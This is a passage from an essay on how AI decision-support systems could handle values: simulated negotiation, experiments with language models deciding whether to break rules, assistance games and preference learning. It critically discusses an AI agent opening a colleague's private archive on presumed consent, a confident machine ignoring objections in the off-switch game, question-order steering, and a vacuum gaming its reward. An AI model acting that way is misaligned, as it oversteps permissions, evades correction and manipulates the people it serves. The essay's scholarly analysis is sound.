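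Subtracting a cost from a product makes the choice of method depend on the units again. If the bank's gains are recorded in units four times as large, the products are 2 for Z and 3 for Y. The rule now scores 1 and the simulation 0, so the machine should use the rule, although only the units have changed. Using the logarithm of the product would fix this, because a change of units would then add the same amount to every method's score. Levine and colleagues present their formula as one option among several, so this problem doesn't refute their broader view.

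A more important issue is that the bank pays for the computing, while the applicant gets much of the benefit of a careful simulation. A bank that sets the cost term high enough will always use its stored rule.

### Language models as negotiators

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They used 240 short stories in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. In one, an AI project assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is travelling and can't be reached. Without the email, the team, including Chloe, may miss out on a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. This is one of 120 "hard" stories, where breaking the rule would benefit everyone. In the 120 "easy" stories, breaking it would do serious harm for a small benefit to one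 person. For example, an assistant could open a colleague's confidential genetic data to save someone 15 minutes.

Each model answered under four different prompts:

- give a yes or no with no reasoning;
- find the obvious rules and apply them;
- simulate a negotiation between everyone involved;
- first choose between rules and negotiation, keeping negotiation for unusual cases with moderate or high stakes.

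The models got nearly all the easy stories right under every prompt. On the hard stories, accuracy was low with rules and nearly perfect with simulated negotiation, which also produced the most text. When the models chose a method first, accuracy and text length fell in between, because they mostly used rules for the easy stories and switched to negotiation more often for the hard ones. Choosing first helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. Answering without reasoning took very little text and was reasonably accurate, though clearly worse on the hard stories.

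This shows that models can follow the different procedures and that the procedures differ in how much computation they use. It is much weaker evidence that simulated negotiation gives better moral answers. Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key using mutual benefit as the standard, so "break the rule" was correct in every hard story and "follow it" in every easy one. The negotiation prompt told the models to look for mutual benefit and to treat whatever the bargainers agreed on as the moral answer, so their near-perfect scores mostly show that they followed instructions. A program that always said to follow the rule would get every easy story right and every hard one wrong, much like the rule-based prompt. The instruction to save negotiation for unusual, high-stakes cases also closely matches how the hard stories were built, and real cases won't be sorted so neatly.

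The negotiation prompt also told the models to assume that their answer would set no precedent. That assumption is reasonable for a person facing a strange one-off situation, but not for software that many companies use. If an assistant opens Chloe's archive because she would probably agree, it will open other people's archives for the same reason, and employees will learn that an AI system may open their private folders whenever it predicts that they wouldn't mind. Universalisation, one of the nine methods, would take this into account, but the experiment didn't include it.

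### Training a model to reach agreements

A model can also learn to negotiate during training. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. They generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants to minimise cost and one that wants to maximise quality. In each round of training:

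1. The two copies each get a persona and discuss a dilemma for up to seven turns.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they have, the trained copy writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they haven't, the score is 0.
4. The training makes the dialogues that led to higher scores more likely.

The score measures "collective agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, compare the trained model's answers to 100 new conflicts with the original model's. GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's way of resolving the conflict in 57% or 63% of the comparisons that counted, depending on how the models generated text. It chose a version trained on the same objective without negotiation over the original in only 40% or 42%. Practising negotiation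 therefore seems to help, although the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the dilemmas and personas.

No people took part, however, and the personas stand for values instead of affected people. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the innocent. The trained model's answer recommends persuading the client to come forward voluntarily and states that this "ensures" that the prisoner is cleared, which is false if the client refuses. GPT-5.2 criticised the original model's answer for overpromising in the same way, yet preferred the trained model's answer. Nobody in the negotiation represented the prisoner, who has the most at stake and might have pointed out that the client could refuse.

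Scoring every failed negotiation as 0 is another problem. In a real bargain, a person is sometimes right to walk away, and under the Nash product, failing to agree is the correct result when a deal would leave one side worse off. A model trained this way learns that almost any deal is better than none. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97% during training, but this is an improvement only if the additional agreements were good.

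To involve people again, Levine and colleagues propose that separate AI systems each argue for one affected party, and that a human committee accept or reject the outcome before anyone uses it for training.

### When people think a rule can be broken

The answer key in the experiment with AI agents is based on the assumption that a rule may be broken if everyone affected would agree. Many people seem to judge this way. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), a study partly funded by TANGO, asked 360 people online about a man called Hank. A stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. The offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son. Each person saw one version and judged ten kinds of damage. Another 100 people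 estimated how much an owner would have to be paid to allow each kind.

More people found the damage acceptable when the offer was larger, and fewer did when the owner would demand more compensation. People would answer this way if they were imagining whether Hank and his neighbour could strike a deal. They would also answer this way if they only wanted the greatest total benefit, so Levine and colleagues asked how much of the money Hank should hand over. Many people said half. Others chose roughly the amount the owner would demand, provided the offer was large enough to cover it. Someone who cares only about total benefit has no particular reason to pick that amount.

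A second experiment, with 163 people, distinguished further between the explanations. This time Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve. Hank had also read about Carol, whose house had been repainted by accident. About 42% said Hank should take the offer and pay only Steve, and nobody said he should pay only Carol. Under 2% said he should give the money to charity, although that would probably do the most good. People seemed to think that Hank owed Steve something because he needed Steve's agreement.

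People also considered what the particular neighbour was like. They chose to accept the offer and share the money more often when he was described as reasonable than when he was described as unreasonable and likely to refuse. The first test, with 145 people, was inconclusive, but a repeat with 582 found a clear difference.

These explanations don't cover a large group of participants. In the first experiment, about 60% rejected every case, and in the second, about 42% said that Hank should refuse. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them may also have imagined a bargain, but expected the neighbour to be outraged. They propose telling such people that the neighbour would be happy with compensation. This should change the minds of those who were worried about outrage, but not of those who think the rule applies regardless.

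Stanford and Poulin argue in *The difference between street parking and slavery* that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, not as terms they are free to renegotiate. On this view, many people would reject exceptions based on what those affected would agree to, and the high rate of refusal fits this. In practice, many of the people affected by a machine that made such exceptions might object to the method itself, even when the exception would benefit them.

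### Consent that nobody gave

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that hypothetical consent binds nobody. He was objecting to John Rawls, who had asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before you learned what it was worth, you aren't obliged to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Likewise, an applicant who would have agreed to terms Y hasn't agreed to them, and Chloe hasn't agreed to have anyone open her archive.

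Contractualists can reply that the imagined agreement is meant to test whether a decision can be justified to each person affected, not to bind anyone. Doctors already do something similar when they ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Her likely wishes don't amount to consent, but they are a better guide than the doctor's own.

Applying the agreement people would reach works best when nobody can ask them. In the original Hank experiments and the AI stories, the owner was always a stranger, away or otherwise unreachable. In most decision support, the person is available. The patient is in the room, and the loan applicant has filled in a form and is waiting for an answer. Simulating their wishes instead of asking about them needs a better justification than saving time and money.

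Levine and colleagues include real negotiation among their methods, and say that the machine has to determine when to bring people back in. But under their formula, asking the applicant is worthwhile only if her answer is likely to lead to better terms. If the machine can already predict her answer with certainty, there is no point in asking. People who think consent matters in itself would want her to be asked even then. Adding a benefit for having been asked would bring the formula closer to their view, but somebody would have to decide how large that benefit should be.

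Research on fairness gives the critics some support. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, note that people often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject if they think the procedure was fair. The usual criteria for a fair procedure include that those affected have a say and that mistakes can be corrected. A simulation gives the applicant neither, even if its result is what she would have negotiated. The bank could meet both criteria by showing her the proposed terms and what the system assumed about her, and letting her correct those assumptions before the decision is final.

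### Getting people wrong

Letting people correct the assumptions would also help with a second objection, that the simulated people may not resemble the real ones. Someone who wants to spill bleach on a neighbour's lawn, for example, can easily persuade himself that the neighbour never liked the lawn. Mullen and Bauman cite evidence that negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it, and that they can misunderstand the other side even after negotiating. Levine and colleagues had the same concern in the Hank experiments.

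A machine has no financial stake of its own, but its estimates can still favour the organisation that built or configured it. It may also have little information about the person. Levine and colleagues allow a simulation to fill gaps with reasonable assumptions about what people are like, which can introduce stereotypes. A lending system might assume that an older applicant wants low monthly payments because most older applicants do. If she plans to sell her house and repay early, a loan with a high early repayment charge could leave her worse off than no loan, even though the simulation records her as having agreed to it.

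Assuming that people are more demanding than average reduces this risk. In the Hank experiments, estimates of how much an owner would want varied enormously, because one person's mailbox is a cheap box and another's was carved by a grandfather. To model people's judgements, Levine and colleagues used a figure at least as high as about 90% of the estimates. A machine could use a similar margin, though this is least useful when the machine could have asked the owner. It would turn down some deals that the real person would have welcomed, and would still short-change about one owner in ten.

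### Who takes part, and what happens if they don't agree

Before simulating any negotiation, someone has to decide who takes part, and the Nash product is sensitive to this choice. If a rival lender would lose the applicant's business under either set of terms, including it makes agreement impossible. Including a party who neither gains nor loses makes every product zero. Excluding the rival seems obvious, but whether to include other borrowers, who may pay slightly more if the loan goes bad, is less clear. In the example outputs for Chloe's story, DeepSeek R1 listed the company's clients as affected when told to simulate a negotiation, but left them out when told to choose a method first. It reached the same answer both times, though the difference could matter in a closer case.

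For the choice between treatments A and B, the patient's value weight was 0.6, the doctor's 0.35 and the hospital's 0.2. A contractualist would treat these weights differently. The patient bears both risks, so her weight describes what she stands to gain or lose. The doctor's weight is an opinion about what is good for someone else, so it gives the doctor no claim, although she may have other interests at stake, such as her workload or legal liability. The hospital has an interest because it publishes its death rates. It can argue for that interest in the imagined negotiation, but it has no right to make its weight the standard for everyone.

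Even with the participants settled, the result depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Option B is better by 0.05 under the patient's own weight, and A is better by the same amount under the hospital's. If the disagreement point is A, the hospital has no reason to accept B, so the patient gets A. If it is the patient's own choice, she has no reason to accept A, so she gets B. Unless the parties can trade something else, the outcome is always the disagreement point. Medical ethics gives a good reason to use the patient's choice as the disagreement point, since it is her body, but someone has to make that value judgement before the machine starts.

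The lending example shows how a bargain can pass on existing inequality. Suppose that the applicant has an offer from another lender that is worth 2 to her, while Z is worth 3 and Y is worth 5. Her gains are therefore 1 and 3, as before, and the product favours Y. Then the other lender withdraws. Her fallback is now worth 0, so both gains go up by 2:

| Terms | Bank's gain | Applicant's gain | Product |
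|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 20 |

Z now has the higher product, so the applicant ends up with something worth 3 instead of 5. Neither set of terms has changed, and she was never going to take the other offer. She gets a worse deal because she has become easier to satisfy. The recommendation switches once her fallback drops by more than 1, so a machine that underestimates her fallback by that much will make the same recommendation by mistake. A better fallback for the bank has a similar effect. If other customers are queuing for loans and the bank's fallback improves by 3, its gains in the original example shrink to 5 and 1, and Z has the higher product, 5 to 3.

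The same problem arises with another solution that Levine and colleagues mention besides the Nash product, which compares each side's gain with the most it could have got. With only two sets of terms, one way to apply this solution is to look at the side that gets the smaller share of its maximum under each set, and pick the set where that share is larger. Before the other lender withdraws, the choice is Y, where the bank gets half of its maximum and the applicant gets all of hers. Afterwards the choice is Z, because the applicant's share under Z has risen from a third to three-fifths.

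People with poor alternatives do settle for less, so this may well be accurate as a prediction of what people would agree to, but it is much harder to defend as a standard of fairness. Mullen and Bauman object that a full theory of moral judgement also has to address whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements reached through coercion, but the applicant, who just has nowhere else to go, isn't being coerced.

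Contractualists can respond by hiding the bargainers' positions from them, as Rawls proposed, so that nobody can exploit a strong one. A simpler option for lending is to use a standard fallback, such as the offer a similar applicant could expect in a competitive market, so that one person's bad luck doesn't worsen her terms. Levine and colleagues also suggest giving everyone's welfare equal weight by default. That removes the effect of the fallback, but in this example it amounts to maximising the sum, which favours Z both before and after the other lender withdraws.

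Each of these options can lead to a different loan. Because the bank configures the system, it can choose the fallback that suits it and then describe the result as what both sides would have agreed to. It often has a financial reason to do so. An applicant or regulator could check this only if the bank disclosed who took part in the simulated negotiation and what the system assumed each of them would have without a deal.

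## The view that the machine should learn the decision-maker's values and stay uncertain about them

In the treatment example, the hospital set the machine's value weight to 0.2, although the patient's is 0.6. On the third view, nobody should set the machine's weight. The machine should start out not knowing the person's weight, w, learn about it from what the person chooses and says, and keep track of how unsure it still is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of this approach. He wants machines to aim only to satisfy people's preferences, to start out uncertain about what those are, and to treat people's behaviour as evidence about them.

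The main argument for this view is that people are bad at writing down what they want. If designers reward a robot vacuum cleaner for picking up dirt, it can score highest by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. A machine has reason to treat a complaint as information about what people want only if it treats its objective as a guess.

Learning one person's values also avoids having to decide who takes part in an imagined negotiation. In most of what follows, that person is the patient, who uses the system herself and so is both the decision-maker and the person affected.

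### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into what researchers now call an assistance game. Its two players, a person and a machine, receive the same payoff, which depends on a quantity θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both players know the initial probability of each possible value. Each player sees the other's actions, and the machine updates its belief about θ after each action the person takes. In the treatment example, θ is the value weight w.

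The machine's job is to help the person get what she wants, without taking on her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should get her some, but it doesn't come to want coffee itself.

Because the payoff is shared, the person has a reason to teach the machine, even if she has to give something up to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ.

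Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, a robot built to assume that she makes whatever she likes best will infer that θ is below 0.5. It will act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, which are worth 50. By giving up 0.02 at the start, she gains 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

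Hardly any patient would accept a worse treatment to teach a machine, so in medicine the machine has to learn from hypothetical choices and explanations. The best strategies in the game also pose a coordination problem, because they assume that the two players could agree in advance on how to interpret each action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that what an action reveals depends on what the person would have done if she had wanted something else. Virtual bargaining could settle such interpretations, so the two views are more complementary than they first appear.

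### Learning a value weight from choices

Suppose the machine initially treats all values of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the patient then chooses B over A. If she always picks the treatment with the lower expected loss by her own standard, her choice shows only that w is above 0.4, so it could be 0.41 or 0.95. If the machine had to act without learning more, it should act as though w were 0.7, the average of the remaining range.

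The next question narrows the range most if it cuts it in half, so the machine should offer a pair of treatments with a switching weight of 0.7. For example, treatment E could have a 20% risk of death and a 30% risk of the side effect, and treatment F risks of 27% and 20%. The switching weight is 0.07 ÷ 0.10 = 0.7. A patient whose weight is 0.6 will choose E, and the machine can continue in the same way:

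| Switching weight of the pair | Her choice | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (A or B) | B, with fewer side effects | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.7 (E or F) | E, with fewer deaths | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0.55 | fewer side effects | 0.55 to 0.7 |
| 0.625 | fewer deaths | 0.55 to 0.625 |

Halving the range is the best strategy only if the aim is to learn w itself. If the next real decision is between treatments C and D, whose switching weight is 0.3, her first answer already shows that she prefers D, so more questions would waste her time.

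People also make mistakes. If the patient picks the wrong treatment one time in ten, her choice of B raises the probability that w is above 0.4 from 60% to 93%, and the machine can't rule out the lower values. Researchers usually assume that mistakes become more common as the options get closer in value. In the standard model, the probability of choosing one option over another is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

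where β says how reliably the person picks the better option. This creates a difficulty for the halving strategy. By the patient's own standard, E and F differ by only 0.01, so one of the most informative questions is also one that she could easily get wrong.

### Why uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why an uncertain machine would let people overrule it. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, giving her the chance to switch it off. If she stops it exactly when the action would be bad for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

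In decision support, the person usually has the final say, so the closest equivalent is whether the machine asks before recommending anything. Before the patient has made any choices, B has the lower expected loss, at 0.325 against 0.35 for A. A machine that recommends B without asking will be wrong 40% of the time, and each error adds an average of 0.05 to her loss. Asking therefore reduces her expected loss by 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, which is equivalent to lowering her risk of death by two percentage points. A machine that was certain that w was 0.5 would also recommend B, but it would calculate no benefit from asking.

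Asking her helps less if she makes mistakes. Averaged over all the possible weights, she loses 0.065 by choosing the wrong treatment. If she does so with probability e, following her choice loses e × 0.065 on average, which is less than 0.02 only when e is below about 31%. Suppose the machine has already narrowed w to between 0.3 and 0.7. The average is still 0.5 and the machine still favours B, but asking is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 10% of the time. As the machine becomes more certain about w, she has to be more reliable for it to defer to her.

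Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are only partly rational, the machine must be uncertain to keep deferring to them. The danger is a machine that is confident and wrong. If it mistakenly settles on w = 0.2, it will treat the patient's objections as errors, and the argument for deference gives no protection.

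The machine can also have reasons to defer besides uncertainty about values. The doctor may know something the machine doesn't, such as how frail the patient looks, and this would matter even if the machine knew w exactly. A calculation based only on expected losses also leaves out any value consent has in itself.

### An experiment in two-way alignment

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether robots could learn people's values during a task, and whether people could tell what the robots had learned. Students played a computer game in which they commanded three robot scouts crossing a dangerous map of 20 by 20 squares. Besides finding a safe path, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. The game gave each player percentages for how much each of these four goals mattered.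 The scouts started by assuming 25% for each. Players couldn't tell them the real percentages and could only accept or reject each scout's proposed route.

The scouts updated their estimate in two steps:

1. They assumed that players accept routes that serve the important goals. If a player accepted a route towards a suspicious device, the scouts gave more weight to investigating devices and less to the other goals.
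2. They assumed that the player was trying to teach them. With three proposals there are eight possible combinations of acceptances and rejections, so the scouts asked which percentages would make the player's combination more helpful than the other seven, and moved their estimate further in that direction.

The analysis covered 135 players in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals. A second also got a brief reason for each proposal, for example that the route was among the best for saving time. The third got a fuller explanation, including what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimates of the player's values were changing.

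Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts ordered 75% of the pairs of goals correctly, compared with 60% for 0.2 and 50% for guessing. The scouts in all three groups learned in the same way, so the improvement must have come from the players, who gave more useful feedback when they knew the reasons for a proposal.

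Players also had to estimate what the scouts currently believed. Those who saw only proposals did not improve at this. Both kinds of explanation helped, and the full explanations helped most. This is good evidence for TANGO's idea that explanations and corrections should flow in both directions, because players could not work out the scouts' values just by watching their behaviour.

This is an early result, far from clinical use. The game assigned the players their values, so the study didn't test the scouts with anyone who was unsure what she wanted. The correlation measures only the order of the goals, but the patient and the machine in the treatment example choose differently even though they agree on the order. Players in the three groups trusted the scouts about equally, and Yuan and colleagues left testing whether better alignment improves task performance to later research.

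The experiment also doesn't show that the second step of the scouts' inference helped, since all the scouts used it. If a player isn't trying to teach, that step could mislead the scouts. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that assuming a person is teaching when she isn't is worse for a machine than taking her literally when she is. A designer who doesn't know whether patients will try to teach the machine should therefore have it take their answers literally.

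Later work has made more progress on the machine's side. Earlier assistance games typically had around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games in which the assistant sees the person's action and, after responding, the payoff that both receive. A hospital system would rarely see the payoff, because nobody records how well a treatment turned out by the patient's own standard.

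### Learning from demonstrations, conversations and reasons

A system that learns values for decision support should ideally learn them in a form that people can read and correct. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate learning what each value means in a particular setting, such as what counts as a safe route, from learning how much weight each person gives to each value. They tested their method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The values in the driving example were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. The same would happen in medicine if the treatments with the lowest risk of death were always the most painful, because a patient who refused one might be avoiding the pain or the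 side effects.

People's past behaviour is a poor guide to their values when they want to change that behaviour. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, point out that someone who asks a health app for help exercising more doesn't want it to infer from his past behaviour that he prefers not to exercise. They propose that the user and the system talk about what has gone wrong. In their example, John complains about his exercise schedule, and the system asks whether he has lost motivation. He says he hasn't but wants more variety, so the system adds swimming. A system that only counted missed sessions might have concluded that he wanted to exercise less.

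When people are asked about their values, their answers are often incomplete and don't match what they do in real life, as Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) note in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*. They recommend combining people's choices with the reasons they give, and asking about concrete cases. For example, "Why did you choose B?" is easier to answer well than "How much do you value avoiding side effects?"

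*Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025), a paper connected to TANGO, suggests ways for people to explain their judgements to a machine. A doctor could move sliders to show that a high white blood cell count counted strongly towards her diagnosis (0.8), fever moderately (0.4) and the patient's history only a little (0.2). She could also accept the machine's result but reject its reason, which would reveal when she and the machine agree for conflicting reasons.

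Dix and colleagues' most interesting suggestion is to build on systems that challenge the user. When a doctor classifies a new case, the machine finds a very similar one that she classified differently and asks about it. She might answer that the first patient's blood pressure was much higher. The machine then looks for another case that tests this answer, and so on. It could question a value weight in the same way, by pointing out to a patient who has just chosen B that last year she accepted a similar side effect to reduce her risk of death. She may have changed her mind, or made a mistake on one of the two occasions, and only she can say which. They haven't tested these ideas, and acknowledge that getting a learning algorithm to use such explanations is an open problem.

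Similar questions could help a rejected loan applicant find a way to get approved. Suppose the bank would accept her if she paid off £3,000 of debt and reapplied in two months, or paid off £1,000 and reapplied in ten. The first route requires her to pay off £2,000 more but saves eight months. If she picks it, avoiding a month's delay is worth more than £250 to her, and the next question can test a higher figure. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to keep such questioning short. The system first uses data from many people to find a few patterns that account for most of the differences in their preferences. It then only has to estimate how strongly each pattern applies to the new person, which takes very few comparisons. The method will work less well for someone unlike the people in the original data.

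An applicant might also pick the slower route because she doesn't have £3,000. A system that concluded she didn't mind waiting would have mistaken what she can afford for what she wants, and might then offer her even slower routes. It should ask what she can do before asking what she prefers.

### Choices don't identify values by themselves

All these methods need some assumption about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even a complete record of everything a person would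 ever do is compatible with her wanting anything.

The patient's choice of B, for example, has at least three explanations:

- she has a weight above 0.4 and chose well;
- she has a weight below 0.4 and reliably picks the treatment that is worse for her;
- she has no view about the treatments and picks whichever comes second on the list.

If the machine assumes she is right nine times out of ten, her choice implies a 93% probability that w is above 0.4. If it assumes she is wrong nine times out of ten, the probability is 14%.

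The second explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that telling the machine to prefer simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. The programs for a person who rationally pursues her goals and a person who perversely pursues the opposite goals are almost the same length, since the second program only adds two minus signs. Explanations such as "she wants nothing and just behaves like this" are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person, with her particular biases, is probably much more complicated.

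Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that a machine can learn people's values. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the evidence. A machine could use the same assumptions, for example that patients rarely choose a treatment because they want to suffer. But these assumptions are value judgements that someone has to make before the learning starts, which weakens the claim that a machine can get its values entirely from the user.

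For decision support, I think the extreme cases matter less than ordinary errors that look like values.<br>

One such error is a mistaken belief. If the patient wrongly thinks that B carries a 25% risk of death instead of 30%, the switching weight as she sees it is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2. Her choice of B then shows only that w is above 0.2, but a machine that assumes she knows the real risks will conclude that it is above 0.4. Economists have the same problem, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and often assume that people's beliefs are accurate. When they know the goal, they can instead infer beliefs from choices. For example, professional tennis players want to win the game, so their serves reveal what they believe about their chances. The machine knows neither the patient's goal nor her beliefs in advance, but it can at least ask her what she thinks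 the risks are before it interprets her choice.

People can also seem indifferent between two options because they haven't noticed how the options differ. The standard model treats options that people choose about equally often as about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one may be much better for a reason that is easy to miss, such as a drug interaction mentioned on the fourth page of the leaflet. Choices depend on the difference in value multiplied by the attention people give it, and choices alone can't separate the two.

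Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose people choose leaflet P over Q 55% of the time, P over R 55% of the time, and Q over R 80% of the time, because R has an obvious flaw that is easiest to see next to Q. A majority prefers P to each of the others. But if each pair is compared equally often, the standard model ranks the leaflets by total wins, so Q comes first. More data of the same kind won't correct this. Xing found signs of the problem in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on language models. The votes contained more circular preferences than chance would explain.

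One partial remedy is to use response times as well as choices. In a separate set of visual comparisons, Xing found that response times gave information about the size of a difference that was missing from the choices. Another is to let β vary with the context, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes, so that the machine gives less weight to answers that a known bias has probably distorted. This requires knowing where the biases are, which again depends on an assumption about how people err.

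Knowing which side of the switching weight the patient is on is enough for a choice she has already faced, but a new choice requires a formula that connects the two choices. Without one, the machine may be able to infer little. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if a person is still learning what to do, and the machine assumes only that she eventually does well, it can in general infer only her preferred action in each situation. The machine could not then use her choice of B over A to predict her choice between C and D. Many patients are still learning what to do, because they are facing their illness for the first time.

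### Preferences that form during the questioning

An assistance game treats the person's values, θ, as fixed before the game begins. But many patients have never compared a risk of death with a risk of a side effect, so they may not have decided how to weigh the two until someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values.

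Suppose a patient's answers imply a weight of 0.3 when the machine describes the deaths first, and 0.5 when it describes the side effects first. Since the switching weight is 0.4, the machine can get her to choose either treatment by changing the order. Whichever treatment it recommends will then match her stated preference, and a test of agreement will show perfect alignment. Yuan and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this, because the game fixed the players' values.

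Liscio and colleagues think it is partly good that people form values while being questioned. People often discover what matters to them by reflecting on a concrete case or talking to someone who disagrees, and a good doctor helps patients do this. But it is hard to distinguish helping someone form a view from steering her towards one. Asking in both orders is a simple check. If the answers fall on opposite sides of 0.4, the machine should treat the whole range from 0.3 to 0.5 as open, show her both treatments and tell her that her answers differed.

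This check only works if the designers want it to. If they reward the system for agreement or quick decisions, it may learn to ask questions in whichever order produces those results. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern that health app providers can use the same personalisation techniques to steer users towards the providers' own ends. They argue that an open conversation is harder to use in this way than hidden inferences from data, though a conversation can also be manipulative.

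### Whether preferences can stand in for values

A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be compared on a single scale. For example, a patient may refuse a treatment because a side effect would leave her unable to care for her daughter. A model that gives the side effect a weight of 0.6 might predict her choice, but it leaves out her reason, so its prediction would be wrong once her daughter had moved away.

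Some choices may also not reflect a preference. If a patient chooses treatment A half the time and treatment B half the time, the standard model implies that they are equally good for her. Suppose A's risk of death then falls from 20% to 19%. If the two treatments were equal before, she should now prefer A. If she is still torn, she probably can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes models that let people say two options are incomparable, so the machine doesn't have to interpret a forced choice as a preference.

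Defenders of assistance games can reply that θ doesn't have to be a single number and can represent reasons, commitments or anything else that affects how well the machine serves the person. That answers the objection in principle, but a richer θ takes more evidence to learn and is even harder to identify from the person's choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by the people concerned. The difference is clearest when the doctor uses the system and the patient doesn't. A machine that learns the doctor's weight of 0.35 will recommend A, and the better it learns, the more reliably the patient with a weight of 0.6 will get the wrong treatment. If the doctor consults her patients, she will choose A for some and B for others, and a machine designed to learn a single weight will treat this variation as carelessness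 by someone whose weight is close to 0.4. A doctor's role is to advise each patient according to that patient's values. A machine that followed the same standard would learn a separate weight for each patient, and would use the doctor's choice as evidence of that weight only when she had consulted the patient.

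## The view that people should supply the values and the machine only information

On the fourth view, the machine doesn't need the patient's weight. It reports the four risks of treatments A and B, and can add the switching weight of 0.4, which follows from those risks. The patient then considers how much the side effect matters to her and chooses B.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a way doctors and patients already divide the work like this, called the informative model, in which the doctor provides information and the patient provides values. The machine would take over some of the doctor's part, and the patient would still provide the values.

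### The case for leaving values out

A system that only estimates probabilities has no goals that could conflict with anyone's. Nobody has to choose its value weight, simulate an agreement on its behalf or work out what a patient's choices reveal about her. Its mistakes are also easier to find, because people can check its estimates against outcomes, which they can't do with a value weight. If it gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death and 35 of them die, the estimates were probably too low, and people with very different values can agree on that.

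Responsibility is clearer too. When a program recommends a treatment and a doctor approves it, the doctor can blame the program, the hospital can blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can point out that the doctor had the final say. If the program only reports risks, whoever weighed them made the decision and can be asked to defend it.

Patients seem to want this arrangement. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* summarises literature in which patients want AI to support physicians, not replace them. The values they mention also depend on the decision. When planning end-of-life care, for example, they talk about independence and dignity. The weights a machine learns from one decision could therefore be wrong for the next, whereas a patient who supplies her own values can change them each time.

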